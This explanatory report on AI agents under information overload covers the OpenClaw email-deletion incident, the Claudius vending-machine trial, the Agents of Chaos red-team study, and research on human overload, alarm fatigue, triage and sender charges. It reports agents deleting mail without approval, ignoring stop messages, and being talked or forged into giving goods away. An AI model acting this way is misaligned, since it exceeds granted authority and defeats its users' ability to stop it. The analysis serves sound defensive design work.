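- Another user on X suggested that the agent had instructions to be proactive. Yue replied, as Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports, that she had deleted all the ones she could find beforehand, but might have missed something. She called this the part she hadn't figured out yet.
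- Agents sometimes break rules they can still see. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes a study by researchers at Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon in which agents exceeded the authority their users had granted in 19.2% of test runs. The rate must depend heavily on the tasks, so it doesn't tell us how likely this was in Yue's inbox.

Several of these could be true at once. A summary that mixed an approved archiving job with a request for suggestions might well have turned the request into an approved job.

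When Yue later asked whether the agent remembered being told not to act without approval, it replied that it did and that it had violated the instruction. The question restated the rule, so an agent that had lost the instruction could have produced the same apology. The reply is therefore poor evidence for or against the compaction explanation, even though it seems to contradict it. The text of the compaction summary would be much better evidence. OpenClaw keeps session transcripts that a user can open, but the accounts cited here rely on Yue's posts.

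OpenClaw also had a safeguard against this kind of loss. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, who used the software that same month, found that it prompted the agent to save important information to files before compaction. If Yue's installation did this too, either the agent didn't save the rule or it didn't use what it had saved. After the incident, the agent reported that it had written the need for approval into its memory as a hard rule. That may not help much, since Chen found that compaction can undermine rules in memory too.

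### Why the stop messages failed

The stop messages probably failed for a reason unrelated to compaction. OpenClaw's software checks incoming chat messages for an abort command and, if it finds one, ends the run without calling the model. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a code change released within days of the incident, shows that apart from the command /stop, the old check recognised only six words (stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt), and only when the word was the whole message. The table shows how the old check and the one in OpenClaw 2026.2.24-beta.1, a release from the same week, treat Yue's three messages and two that she could have sent.

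| Message | Old check | Check in 2026.2.24-beta.1 |
|---|---|---|
| "Do not do that" | ordinary chat | ends the run |
| "Stop don't do anything" | ordinary chat | ends the run |
| "STOP OPENCLAW" | ordinary chat | ends the run |
| "Stop" | ends the run | ends the run |
| "Please stop deleting my emails" | ordinary chat | ordinary chat |

If Yue had the version that was current at the time, the single word "stop" should have worked. The code change doesn't name her, but it added two of her messages, almost word for word, as stop commands. It still treated "do not do that" as ordinary chat, and OpenClaw's release notes for 2026.2.24-beta.1 list that phrase as a further addition.

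It is unclear what happened to the messages after the check let them through as ordinary chat. They may have waited in a queue for the run to end, or the model may have read them and carried on. The first would be a failure of the harness and the second a failure of the model, but both would look the same in a screenshot.

Exact matching keeps a request to find a bus stop from ending the run. But a frightened person has to remember the right phrase, and the list of phrases changes. The current list, in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, has added "halt" and no longer includes "wait". A button avoids this problem. Replit's coding agent has a Stop control separate from the options for redirecting the agent or queueing a message. OpenClaw's web interface also had a Stop button, but Yue was using a chat app on her phone.

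OpenClaw has since changed how it handles ordinary messages that arrive during a run. realvco's *v2026.4.29* (2026) dates the new default, called steering, to 29 April. According to OpenClaw's *Command queue*, the software now passes such a message to the model before its next decision, after any running tool finishes. "Please stop deleting my emails" would therefore reach the model sooner than it might have in February. But if the agent had put the whole deletion loop into one command, the loop could finish before the model saw the message. Even if the model saw it in time, it might not obey.

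### The newsroom vending machine

Yue's agent had one user and a lot of mail. In late 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* tested an agent that received messages from a newsroom full of people. Joanna Stern's account, which To Vima reprints, describes a three-week trial in which the agent, called Claudius, ran a vending machine. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Anthropic supplied the model, and the startup Andon Labs built the system around it.

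Claudius kept to its rules when a handful of colleagues were in the channel. Stern then let in nearly 70 journalists. One reporter needed more than 140 messages over several hours to talk Claudius into a promotion that made everything free. The promotion was meant to last a day, but another colleague cited an invented company rule and told Claudius to stop charging, and it set every price to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, which it gave away. By then it had lost more than $1,000.

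For the second round, Anthropic switched from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the stronger Sonnet 4.5 and added a second agent as chief executive to supervise Claudius. This worked until the first reporter produced forged company documents, including minutes in which a board suspended the chief executive's powers. Claudius told the chief executive, which accepted the suspension after some discussion, and everything was free again.

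Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius might have broken down because its context window filled up, so that it lost track of its goals and rules as conversations accumulated. A full window could have that effect, and the 140-message exchange must have added a lot of text. But in that exchange a skilled interviewer also spent several hours persuading Claudius, and nobody tried the same arguments on a Claudius with an empty window.

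Most of the other evidence favours persuasion. In Anthropic's earlier trial in its own office, staff also talked Claudius into giving discount codes and free goods, even though it had note-taking tools to keep the full history from overwhelming its context window. Anthropic suspected that Claudius's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree. In a second office trial, better tools and instructions made Claudius much better at honest business, but Anthropic found that the same eagerness to please still left it vulnerable to the more adversarial testers. The Decoder reports that the business became profitable in that phase, with Sonnet 4 and 4.5, even as it expanded to New York and London, so long-running work with many customers didn't ruin the shop by itself. The forged papers could also have worked without a full window, because a document that says the rules have changed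 can mislead an agent that remembers them perfectly.

The crowd may have mattered for a simpler reason, which is that more people made more attempts. If each of 70 people had only a 3% chance of talking Claudius into giving things away, and their chances were independent, the probability that at least one would succeed is

1 − 0.97⁷⁰ ≈ 88%.

A rule in the checkout software against selling below cost without the owner's approval would change this, but a larger context window wouldn't. The chief executive was a weaker safeguard than such a rule because it was another language model and Claudius gave it the same forged story.

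This was also a harder test than most shops would face. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that ran the trial, told Stern that the model had fewer guardrails than the ones Anthropic's customers use, and the shop's customers were journalists trying to break it.

### Two weeks of deliberate stress

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tried to break agents more systematically. They ran OpenClaw agents on separate virtual machines, some with Claude Opus 4.6 and some with the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, and gave them email accounts, a shell and access to the chat service Discord. Twenty researchers spent two weeks probing the agents. Shapira and colleagues write that they weren't trying to estimate failure rates and that one concrete counterexample is enough to demonstrate a vulnerability, so their eleven main cases show what can happen rather than how often.

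Three of the cases concern volume. In the first, a researcher who didn't own the agents tried four ways to make them use resources indefinitely. One attempt failed because the agent checked some files, saw no changes and stopped. In another, two agents talked for about six minutes before one ended the conversation. In the third, a request to monitor a file left two background scripts running with no end condition. In the fourth, the researcher asked two agents to answer each other's messages, and they did so for at least nine days.

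The relay used about 60,000 tokens over nine days. That is as many as 40 emails in the inbox example, and would cost 48 cents at the input price used there. The duration is more alarming than the cost, because nothing in the system was going to end the relay. One of the agents had even scheduled a job to check for new messages indefinitely.

OpenClaw now has a guard against agents that reply to each other, but it probably wouldn't have ended this relay. OpenClaw's *Bot loop protection* gives the default limit as 20 messages between a pair in 60 seconds, with a minute's pause if they exceed it. A pair could exchange 259,200 messages in nine days without reaching that pause. The guard is meant to stop fast loops. *Discord 安全配置指南*, a Chinese guide to configuring OpenClaw, describes one in which a message to everyone in a channel set all the agents answering one another until the channel was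 unusable. The guide recommends that agents answer another agent only when it mentions them by name, but it also reports that the agents had begun to mention each other unprompted. A cap on total turns works better for slow loops. OpenClaw has one for its internal group discussions between agents, which end after at most four rounds or 32 turns.

The relay experiment began with a mistake that is relevant to all of these reports. The researchers had earlier seen two agents replying to each other, apparently without end, and the owner panicked and shut one down. It later turned out that a person had been prompting the agents to continue every few messages. Even with full access to the system, the people running it had misread the cause as it happened.

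In the second case, a researcher sent emails with attachments of about 10 MB each, and the agent's mail server stopped working after ten of them, only about 100 MB in total. The same researcher had asked the agents to remember every conversation, so they also kept a file that grew with each exchange. They didn't warn the owner about the attachments or the growing file. Because the failure came from running out of storage, a size limit or a quota per sender would have prevented it, but a better model would not have.

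### An agent that couldn't stop replying

The third case shows most clearly what a harness has to do. An agent called Ash had named six researchers in a public post without asking them. One of them complained and rejected each of Ash's remedies as too small. Ash first offered to remove the name, then deleted records from its memory, and finally agreed to leave the server. It announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but replied again each time someone addressed it.

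Ash could not carry out its decision. Whenever a message arrived, the harness called the model, and the model wrote something, even if only that it would write no more. Shapira and colleagues conclude that without a mute function, even a perfectly calibrated agent would have failed here. A written refusal doesn't help against a flood, because the agent has to read the next message before it can refuse again. To save any attention, ordinary software has to enforce the refusal before the harness calls the model.

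A mute function would be simple to build. The agent or its owner would put a sender on a list, and the harness would hold that sender's messages outside the context window. Deciding who may use it is harder. The researcher who pressed Ash to leave also got it to turn away people who had nothing to do with the quarrel, and the same pressure could persuade an agent to mute those people or its owner. The harness should therefore never let the agent mute its owner, who was the effective safeguard in Ash's case. Ash had been promising to leave for more than an hour, but agreed at once to stay after one message from the owner. The harness should also make each mute expire after a set time and show the owner which messages it held back.

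### One session for many people

When an agent deals with several people at once, as Ash and Claudius did, its developer has to decide whether those people should share a context window. Nous Research's agent software, Hermes, gives each person in a channel a separate session by default. According to its documentation, in a shared session one person's long task bloats everyone else's context, and one person's run can interrupt another's follow-up.

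OpenClaw's design is riskier when several people message the same agent. If four people write while the agent is busy, OpenClaw by default gives all four messages to the same run, in order of arrival. When it queues messages instead, it holds up to 20 per session, then drops the oldest and keeps short summaries of them. A burst of later messages can therefore reduce an earlier instruction to a summary before the agent has read it. The release that added the stop phrases also added a check that flags agents that several people seem to be using, and it advises owners of shared agents to restrict the agents' tools and keep personal accounts off them.

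Separate sessions would have only partly helped the vending machine. They would have kept the 140-message argument out of other customers' conversations, but all customers shared one price list, so a change agreed in one session would have applied to everyone.

### Messages that an agent misses

All of these cases became public because something visible went wrong. The more common failure in an overloaded inbox may be that the agent never shows its user an important email, which leaves the user with nothing visible to report.

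Such omissions should become more frequent as people hand over more of their mail. In *How Agents Changed The Way I Manage Email*, Voorhees (2026) describes a "tidal wave of AI-generated pitches" this year that made earlier struggles with email look minor. Agents now do some of the sorting. Siegler (2026), who has also begun to leave email to agents, predicts in *Blame My AI Agent* that people will soon excuse a missed message by saying their agent didn't flag it. The excuse will often be true, but unless the harness records what it did with each message, neither the sender nor the user will be able to tell whether the agent misjudged the message, lost it in a summary or never opened it.

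## Information overload in people and organisations

Psychologists have studied information overload in people since the 1950s, and accountants, hospitals and safety engineers have added evidence from their own work. This research covers a part of triage that tests on language models mostly leave out, in which one overloaded reader passes conclusions on to another. It doesn't show how a language model will behave.

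### The person as a channel

Early experiments treated a person as a communication channel, with signals going in and responses coming out. Taylor (1971), in *A Revised Approach to the Problem of Information Overload*, describes one that the psychologist Hick ran in 1952. Hick arranged ten small lamps in a rough circle and gave each participant a key for every lamp. The time they took to press the right key followed

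*t* = *b* log(*n* + 1),

where *n* is the number of lamps that might light up and *b* is a constant. Going from one possible lamp to three therefore adds as much time as going from three to seven. Estimates of people's capacity in such tasks ranged from about 6 to 24 bits a second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

Around 1960, James G. Miller built a general theory of overload on such results. As input increases, output at first keeps up, then levels off at the channel's capacity, and finally falls towards zero. Miller thought this pattern held for everything from single cells to whole societies.

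The support for it is uneven. In one experiment, a cat's nerve cell responded to every electrical pulse at rates up to 28 a second, but only to every second pulse at 42, every third at 61 and every fourth at 91. At those three higher rates it produced 20 to 23 responses a second, so the output dropped and then stayed roughly level. In people, showing numerals faster produced the predicted fall, but drawing them from a larger set had a less clear effect. Practice could also remove the difference in reaction time between two lights and four, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed capacity.

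Taylor also reports an objection from the psychologist Donald Laming. In information theory, a channel's capacity assumes the best possible coding of very long messages. People pressing keys beside lamps have no chance to use such a code, so exceeding that capacity can't be why they break down. Taylor still accepts that overload is real, and cites the American Stock Exchange, where information processing broke down in 1959 after orders suddenly quadrupled.

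Miller attributed the final fall to confusion. Receive livelock is a more definite mechanism, in which a router spends all its time accepting packets and forwards none. Someone who spends the whole day opening mail could fail in the same way, though the lamp experiments didn't test that.

### Seven responses to overload

Miller's list of people's responses to overload, published in *Information Input Overload and Psychopathology* (1960), has held up better than the curve. Each response has a counterpart in AI agents.

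| Response | What a person does | Counterpart in an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Leaves some items unhandled | The harness drops old text, or the agent reaches its step limit with mail unread |
| Error | Handles items wrongly | The agent acts on a look-alike or an outdated meeting time |
| Queuing | Puts items off until a quieter time | The harness holds messages until the current task ends |
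| Filtering | Deals with some kinds of item and ignores others | The harness lets through only known senders |
| Approximation | Responds less precisely | The agent sorts mail into a few broad classes or works from a summary |
| Multiple channels | Divides the work | Sub-agents each read part of the mail |
| Escape | Leaves, or cuts off the input | The harness mutes a sender or ends the session |

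Error is the only response that never helps. The others each give up something different to keep working. Queuing delays messages but loses none, provided the queue has room and the messages have no deadline. Omission loses the message, possibly without anyone knowing. An overloaded person may slip from queuing to omission without deciding to, whereas a developer can set the order of responses in advance. A harness could queue first, filter when the queue reaches a certain length, and drop messages only as a last resort, recording each one it drops.

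Filtering works best when the reader knows beforehand what to look for. In experiments that Taylor describes, people heard two questions at once. They generally managed to answer the right voice if they were told which one beforehand, but did much worse if they were told afterwards. The isolated readers described earlier have this advantage, because the main agent sets the form before any of them opens an email.

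### Conclusions without the evidence

Dividing the work creates a problem that March and Simon called "uncertainty absorption" in *Organizations* (1958). Someone draws inferences from evidence and passes on the inferences instead of the evidence, so the recipient can't judge how good the inferences are. If a clerk reads 50 letters and reports that customers dislike the new form, the recipient can't tell whether 45 of the letters were complaints or only six.

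Agents also drop uncertainty whenever a reader fills in a form. If a reader thinks there is a 60% chance that an email is a genuine invoice and enters "invoice", the main agent sees the same word it would see if the reader were certain. This uncertainty grows along a chain of agents. If a reader, a sub-agent that combines the forms and a main agent that reports to the user are each right 90% of the time, independently, all three are right only 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the time. The user still reads that an invoice is due, with no mention of the doubt.

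March and Simon pointed out that the people who absorb uncertainty gain influence, because everyone above them has to rely on their account. Something similar happened in Chen's compaction experiment, where how often rules were broken depended mostly on which model had written the summary.

Passing the evidence along as well would defeat the purpose, since the recipient would have to read everything. It is better to let the recipient open the evidence when it matters. Hartmann and Weißenberger (2023), in *Information overload research in accounting*, review an experiment by Kelton and Murthy that supports this. Readers of financial reports tend to fixate on the headline earnings figure. In the experiment, letting them click through to the details reduced this fixation, but giving the extra information in footnotes did not.

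For an inbox, isolating the main agent from hostile text also prevents it from checking the email behind a form. The person has to check it instead, so each line of the agent's report should include a link to the original message and the reader's estimate of how likely that line is to be right.

### Interruptions

A message can also do harm by arriving at the wrong moment. Speier, Valacich and Vessey (1999), in *The Influence of Task Interruption on Individual Decision Making*, tested this with 238 students who solved production-planning problems on a computer. At unpredictable moments, the screen cleared and showed a request for information from the student's manager. The students had to either look up the information or dismiss the request before they could go on.

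On simple problems, four interruptions per task cut the time people took from 110 seconds to 91, with no clear change in accuracy. The researchers think that mild pressure narrows attention, which does no harm when a task has few relevant facts. On complex problems, such as choosing warehouse sites from six locations based on five kinds of cost, the interrupted students took 761 seconds instead of 608. These times exclude the interruptions.

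In a second experiment, students who were interrupted 12 times during a complex problem took 1,703 seconds, while those interrupted four times took 831. Each of the eight extra interruptions therefore added about 109 seconds of work on the main problem, compared with about 38 for each of the four interruptions in the first experiment. The students with 12 interruptions also spent less time on each one and answered it less accurately.

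Speier and colleagues report that interruptions also lowered accuracy on complex problems, but this finding is less convincing. In the first experiment, the raw difference was a tiny 0.05 of a standard deviation, and it became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for the students' expertise, spatial ability and gender. The effect on time doesn't have this weakness.

Much of the delay after an interruption probably comes from people having to recall where they were. An agent has the exact text of its earlier work in its context window, so it shouldn't need as much time to recover. But the interrupting message also stays in the window and may distract the agent for the rest of the task. A harness can avoid both problems by holding mail from strangers until the current task is done and letting only the user interrupt.

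### The inverted U

Many writers on overload claim that performance rises with the amount of information up to a point and then falls, forming an upside-down U. Eppler and Mengis examined 97 articles from accounting, marketing, information systems and organisation studies in *A Framework for Information Overload Research in Organizations* (2003), a working paper that became a widely cited review the next year. They acknowledge disputes about the curve but call it "finally confirmed".

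The original curve showed how many of a team's decisions built on one another. In 1965, Streufert and Schroder had teams play a tactical game about invading an island and varied how much information they received. As the amount of information increased, the number of connected decisions rose and then fell. Hartmann and Weißenberger point out that connected decisions aren't necessarily good ones, since a team could base them on useless information. In Eppler and Mengis's later version of the curve, the vertical axis shows decision accuracy instead.

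Chewning and Harrell, a 1990 study they cite for the fall in performance, has a similar gap. According to Hartmann and Weißenberger, it measured how many pieces of information people used, not how often they were right. The researchers also sorted the participants into two groups by how much information they used, and only one group showed the decline.

Hartmann and Weißenberger provide a better test, because they list what happened to accuracy in each accounting experiment and what kind of information the researchers added. Their list contains 22 results from 20 studies:

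| Information added | More accurate | Less accurate | Rise, then fall | No clear change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More items, kind not specified | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| The same data in finer detail | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Relevant items | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Redundant items | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Irrelevant items | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only three of the 22 results show the full curve. In one, by Hirsch and Volnhals, participants couldn't have found the best answer until they received the extra information, so the rise was built into the task. Another, by Impink and colleagues in 2021, comes from financial analysts' real forecasts, which makes it more relevant to ordinary work but weaker evidence about cause.

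This count may slightly understate the evidence for an inverted U. An experiment that compares only two amounts of information can find a rise or a fall but not both, so some of the six declines may be the right-hand half of the curve. Hartmann and Weißenberger conclude that accuracy is likely to fall once the load passes some threshold. That seems reasonable if the threshold can vary by task. For irrelevant information it may be zero, because even the first useless item takes effort to discard.

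A small experiment shows that the decline can begin when people have only three predictors to consider. Handzic (2001), in *Does More Information Lead to Better Informing?*, had 28 graduate students decide how much ice cream a shop at Bondi Beach should make each day. Half of them saw one useful predictor of sales, and the other half saw three: temperature, sunshine and the number of visitors. A formula using all three could explain 87% of the variation in sales, compared with 66% for a formula using one. Yet the students with three predictors did worse. Compared with simply assuming that each day's sales would match the previous day's, their errors were 15% larger, while those of students with one predictor were 6% smaller.

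The statistical test treated the students' 840 decisions as independent, although only 28 people made them, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. The students also received no payment for good decisions. Still, there were only three predictors, and all of them were relevant.

None of these studies gives developers a limit on the number of emails an agent should handle. An agent's owner can look for one by mixing the same 50 messages with known answers into sets of 50, 200 and 1,000 others, and checking when the agent's score on those 50 starts to fall.

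### Feeling informed

People are poor judges of whether they are overloaded. In most of the experiments that Hartmann and Weißenberger reviewed, extra information didn't change participants' confidence, even though it often slowed their decisions and sometimes made them worse. Participants in Chewning and Harrell's study didn't notice that they had begun to use less of the information. Handzic cites several other experiments, including one on forecasts of company earnings, in which confidence rose while accuracy stayed the same or fell.

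O'Reilly found the same mismatch at work in a 1980 survey study, *Individuals and Information Overload in Organizations*. People who reported having more information than they could handle were more satisfied but performed worse. A survey can't show whether too much information hurt their work or whether people who were already struggling asked for more.

Most figures on worker overload also come from surveys, many of them by companies with something to sell. Today's General Counsel's *Is Your Organization Suffering from Information Overload?* (2023) reports a Gartner survey in which 38% of employees called the volume of communications at work "excessive". Gartner sells advice on such problems. Microsoft's *Breaking Down the Infinite Workday* (2025) gives an average of 117 emails and 153 chat messages per worker per day. These counts come from Microsoft's own software, so they don't depend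 on how people feel, but the company sells both that software and an AI assistant to help with the messages.

At the 1,500 tokens per email used in the inbox example, 117 emails a day would take up 175,500 tokens, or most of a 200,000-token window. But more messages don't necessarily mean more load, because an email that the harness never opens uses none of the agent's attention. Rudd and Rudd make the same point about libraries, where adding to the shelves doesn't necessarily burden the people who use them.

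The usual definitions of overload don't suit agents well either. *Information overload*, an article on health services, defines it for a person as a perception that information is arriving faster than they can manage, together with stress they can't cope with. A harness can instead count unread messages, measure how long each one waits and compare the agent's answers on a test set. Asking the agent whether it is coping is likely to be less reliable, since frontier agents predicted their own remaining budgets badly in BAGEN.

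### Alarm fatigue

Hospital monitors present nearly every message as urgent. Their frequent and often false alarms cause alarm fatigue, in which staff respond more slowly or stop responding. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded all the alarms from 77 intensive-care beds for 31 days and counted more than 2.5 million. The audible ones alone came to 187 per bed per day. Of the 12,671 alarms for irregular heart rhythms that the researchers checked, 89% were false.

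Warnings on a screen have the same problem. Many hospital systems show an alert when a doctor prescribes a drug that might be unsafe. A review by van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts.

Doctors sometimes override an alert because they already know about the risk and have decided to accept it, so an override rate doesn't measure how often they make mistakes. With the heart monitors, a nurse who ignored every rhythm alarm would be right 89% of the time but would miss every real emergency. Someone has to review a sample of the overridden alerts to tell sensible overrides from dangerous ones.

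In control rooms, one fault can also set off many alarms at once. Britain's Health and Safety Executive reported that two operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before an explosion there in 1994, or one every 2.4 seconds. The alarms may all have been accurate, but they came too fast for the operators to work out what was wrong.

This evidence applies most directly to the agent's user, who answers its requests for approval. A user who says yes to 99 requests out of 100 is learning to say yes. The harness can record how often the user refuses and how quickly they answer. If they almost never refuse and answer in under a second, that suggests the agent should ask less often, and about larger groups of messages. The agent could also group requests by cause, so that 275 error notices from one broken newsletter service lead to a single question.

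Unlike a person, a fresh copy of a model reads the thousandth alert exactly as it would have read the first. But an agent that has dismissed 999 false alerts in the same context window may read the next one differently, because its context includes those dismissals.

### Emergency triage

Emergency departments have long experience of deciding who can wait. In many American hospitals, a nurse assigns each arriving patient to one of the five levels of the Emergency Severity Index, which range from patients who need life-saving treatment immediately to those who need little more than an examination.

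Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) measured how accurately nurses triage patients in *Evaluation of the Emergency Severity Index in US Emergency Departments for the Rate of Mistriage*. They studied 5.3 million visits to 21 emergency departments in California and used each patient's later care to work out how urgent the case had been. Nurses rated 28.9% of patients as too urgent and 3.3% as not urgent enough.

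The 3.3% is a share of all patients, most of whom could not have been seriously underrated because they were not seriously ill. Among those who went on to need treatment to stabilise a life-threatening condition, nurses had put only 66% in the top two levels. An inbox agent could likewise sort 97% of all mail acceptably and still miss a third of the important emails, so its owner should measure the two rates separately.

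#### What fixed categories achieve

With fixed categories, different nurses answer the same question, and the scale doesn't change as the waiting room fills. The number of levels may also suit human judgement. In the research that Taylor summarises, people could reliably tell apart only about five or six tones when they heard them one at a time. Someone who could identify five high tones, and separately five low ones, could still identify only about five when the two sets were mixed. Adding a second dimension helped more than widening the range of the first. People could distinguish roughly ten positions along a line (about 3.3 bits) and about 21 positions of a dot in a square (4.4 bits).

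Models may have different limits from people, but an urgency score from 0 to 10 may still require finer distinctions than an agent can make consistently. Two short scales, one for how much harm a delay would do and one for how soon that harm would occur, might sort the mail better. The owner can test this by having the agent score the same emails twice.

Some systems also set a time limit for each category. The Manchester Triage System, which is common in Europe, sets target times from immediate treatment to four hours. These limits protect the least urgent patients, who in a strict priority queue could wait for as long as more urgent cases kept arriving. A harness can do the same by moving any email up a class once it has waited a day. During a flood, this would also move up old junk, so the rule should apply only to messages within the per-sender limit.

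#### What re-checking achieves

A patient's first triage category can be wrong, or become wrong while they wait. Under the Canadian Triage and Acuity Scale, nurses should therefore reassess waiting patients, every 15 minutes at the second most urgent level and every two hours at the least urgent. An email's priority can also change while it waits, because its deadline gets closer or a new message changes what it means.

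Re-checking also uses attention and can overfill the urgent class, as it did in the simulated outpatient department. An agent can save most of that attention by re-checking the forms instead of the emails. For 40 waiting messages, that means reading 800 tokens rather than 60,000. Ordinary software can watch the deadlines. With a cap on the urgent class, a message would move in only when another moved out.

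Sax and colleagues measured how accurately nurses sorted patients, but not how much categories or re-checks helped those patients. The case for using both in an inbox therefore rests more on how queues work than on hospital results.

### Copies and colleagues

A harness can start 300 copies of an agent to read the mail and stop them when they finish, but a hospital can't hire 300 nurses for ten minutes. The copies also don't get tired or bored. Miller's "multiple channels" is therefore much easier for agents to use than for people, though the copies still cost money to run.

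However, people who share work also check one another, which copies of an AI agent do badly. In an experiment by Stocks and Harrell that Hartmann and Weißenberger review, groups used more of the information as the amount grew, while individuals did not. The groups' judgements also stayed more consistent. Another study in the review found no difference in accuracy between groups and individuals, but the members of a group at least have different knowledge and make different mistakes.

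Suppose each reader misjudges 10% of emails, and three readers vote on each one. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If all three are copies that fail on the same emails, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time, for three times the work. The error rate for real copies falls somewhere between these two, because chance affects their answers but they share many of their mistakes, as two filters that run on the same model do.

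Few hospital patients can rehearse their symptoms on the nurse who will assess them, but a hostile sender who knows which model reads the mail can often buy access to the same model, try out wordings in private and send only the one that scored highest. A second check should therefore come from a different kind of system, such as another developer's model, or software that checks only whether the user has ever replied to the sender.

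## Why senders flood, and what institutions have tried

A hostile sender can rehearse messages and send hundreds because each one costs almost nothing. The triage methods described so far don't change that cost. Economists have studied what would happen if senders had to pay, and several institutions have had to cope with floods of messages that were free to send.

### Attention as a shared resource

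A flood can build up without anyone wanting one. Anderson and de Palma (2003), in *Information Congestion*, treat a recipient's attention as common property, like a fishing ground that anyone may use. In their model, recipients can't tell messages apart before opening them, so they open some at random. If they read φ of the *n* messages they receive, each message has a φ/*n* chance. People keep sending until, for the last sender to join in,

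(φ/*n*) × (gain if the recipient reads the message) = cost of sending it.

Every extra message lowers the chance for all the others, but its sender has no reason to count that loss.

Suppose an agent reads 20 messages a day, and 100 people could each send it one. Twenty of them would gain $1 if the agent read their message, and the other 80 would gain 20 cents. Sending costs 1 cent. The table shows what happens if the mail service adds a 19-cent charge, and if it then shares the proceeds equally among all 100 people.

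| | No charge | Charge | Charge, proceeds shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Chance that the agent reads a given message | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| Average gain for each of the 20 | 19 cents | 80 cents | 83.8 cents |
| Average gain for each of the 80 | 3 cents | 0 cents | 3.8 cents |

When the proceeds are shared, everyone is better off, including the 80 people who no longer send anything. *Information Overload in a Network of Targeted Communication* (Van Zandt, 2004) shows that when sending is cheap, charging for messages and sharing the proceeds can benefit all senders. The charge alone can do so if senders know enough about who wants their messages.

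For example, say a plumber and a bookseller can both write to two households, and each household reads only one message. The plumber would earn $10 from the first household and $1 from the second, and the bookseller the reverse. If sending is free, both write to both households and earn $5.50 each on average. If each message costs 60 cents, competing for the $1 household isn't worthwhile. Each sender writes only to its $10 household, which is sure to read the message, and earns $9.40.

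In Van Zandt's model, recipients read a fixed number of messages. In Anderson and de Palma's, they read more when the average message is better, so a charge that removes the least useful messages can also increase the attention available. The earlier example showed the reverse effect, where junk made it rational for an agent to stop reading.

The argument for a charge depends on two conditions. First, there must be congestion. Anderson and de Palma find that a small subsidy for senders is better if recipients already read everything and would gladly read more. Second, the senders who gain most must send messages at least as useful to the recipient as anyone else's. If the 20 people in the example who gain $1 are fraudsters, they get about four of the agent's 20 places without a charge and all 20 with one.

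Some senders want to overload the recipient. *Attention Manipulation and Information Overload* (Persson, 2013) models a sender who does this to conceal information from a decision-maker. For example, a company that has to disclose a fault might bury it in 10,000 pages of other documents. A charge for sending messages would deter such a sender only if it exceeded the value of the concealment to them.

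### Computational postage

Bill Gates once suggested charging a penny or less per email, but few people liked the idea of paying. In 1992, the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed a way to discourage mass email without charging money. Before sending an email, the sender's computer has to solve a puzzle that is slow to solve but quick to check. In a well-known later version called hashcash, the puzzle includes the recipient's address and the time, so nobody can reuse a solution. The delay would hardly be noticeable to someone who sends a few emails a day, but over millions of emails it would add up to more computing time than the sender has.

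Laurie and Clayton, in *Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, calculated in 2004 how hard the puzzle would have to be. People were sending about 25 billion legitimate emails and 47 billion spam emails a day. The researchers' goal was to reduce spam to 1% of legitimate email, or 250 million a day. Spammers often sent their mail through other people's hijacked computers, and a single virus had reportedly infected up to a million. To hold a million machines to 250 emails a day each, the puzzle would have to take

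86,400 seconds / 250 ≈ 346 seconds.

The average computer sent only about 60 legitimate emails a day, not counting mailing lists, so it could have stayed within a limit of 250. But many people send their mail in bursts, and records from a large British internet provider suggested that the equivalent hourly limit, about 11 emails, would hinder 13% of legitimate users. Spammers would be using stolen computing time.

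The traffic figures are more than 20 years old, and the calculation assumes that every email needs a puzzle. Adam Back, who invented hashcash, pointed out that senders could solve a puzzle only when they first contact someone. Laurie (2004), in *3. Proof-of-work analysis*, replied that this might well change the result but would add many complications. Back's approach would suit an inbox agent, because the harness can already check whom the user has replied to. Even then, puzzles would do little to stop someone who targets one inbox. At 346 seconds each, 400 emails take about 38 hours of computing, which 100 hijacked machines could finish in 23 minutes.

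### Refundable deposits

A charge on every message also falls on messages the recipient is glad to get. *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2006) proposed a deposit instead. A stranger puts down an amount the recipient has chosen. After reading the message, the recipient either returns the money or keeps it. People the recipient already knows pay nothing.

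Suppose the deposit is 50 cents. A sender whose recipients return it 95% of the time pays an average of 2.5 cents per message, while one whose recipients return it 1% of the time pays 49.5 cents. Senders know what they have written, so before anyone spends time reading a message, its sender can judge how likely the deposit is to be returned.

In the model, deposits can sometimes work better than a filter that never makes a mistake. A survey might be worth $2 to a researcher but waste 10 cents' worth of the recipient's time. A perfect filter acting for the recipient would block it. With a 50-cent deposit, the recipient could read the survey, keep the money and come out 40 cents ahead, and the researcher would still gain $1.50.

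Recipients could keep every deposit, even for messages they liked, but Loder and colleagues give several reasons why they might not. Returning the money shows that the recipient wants to hear more, and a reputation for returning it attracts other good senders. Recipients may also have to compete for senders, or need to write to the same people later. The researchers concede, however, that some recipients might pretend to be interested in order to collect deposits, and that setting the deposit amount could be complicated.

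There is little experimental evidence on charging senders. Loder and colleagues cite a 2003 experiment by Kraut and colleagues in which charging for email made people send fewer messages and choose them more carefully, but recipients didn't take the postage as a sign that a message was valuable.

If the same model reads an email and decides whether to refund the sender's deposit, the sender can use the email to talk the model into a refund, much as the *Wall Street Journal*'s reporters talked Claudius into giving away its stock. It would be safer for ordinary software to return the deposit only when the user replies or approves the refund.

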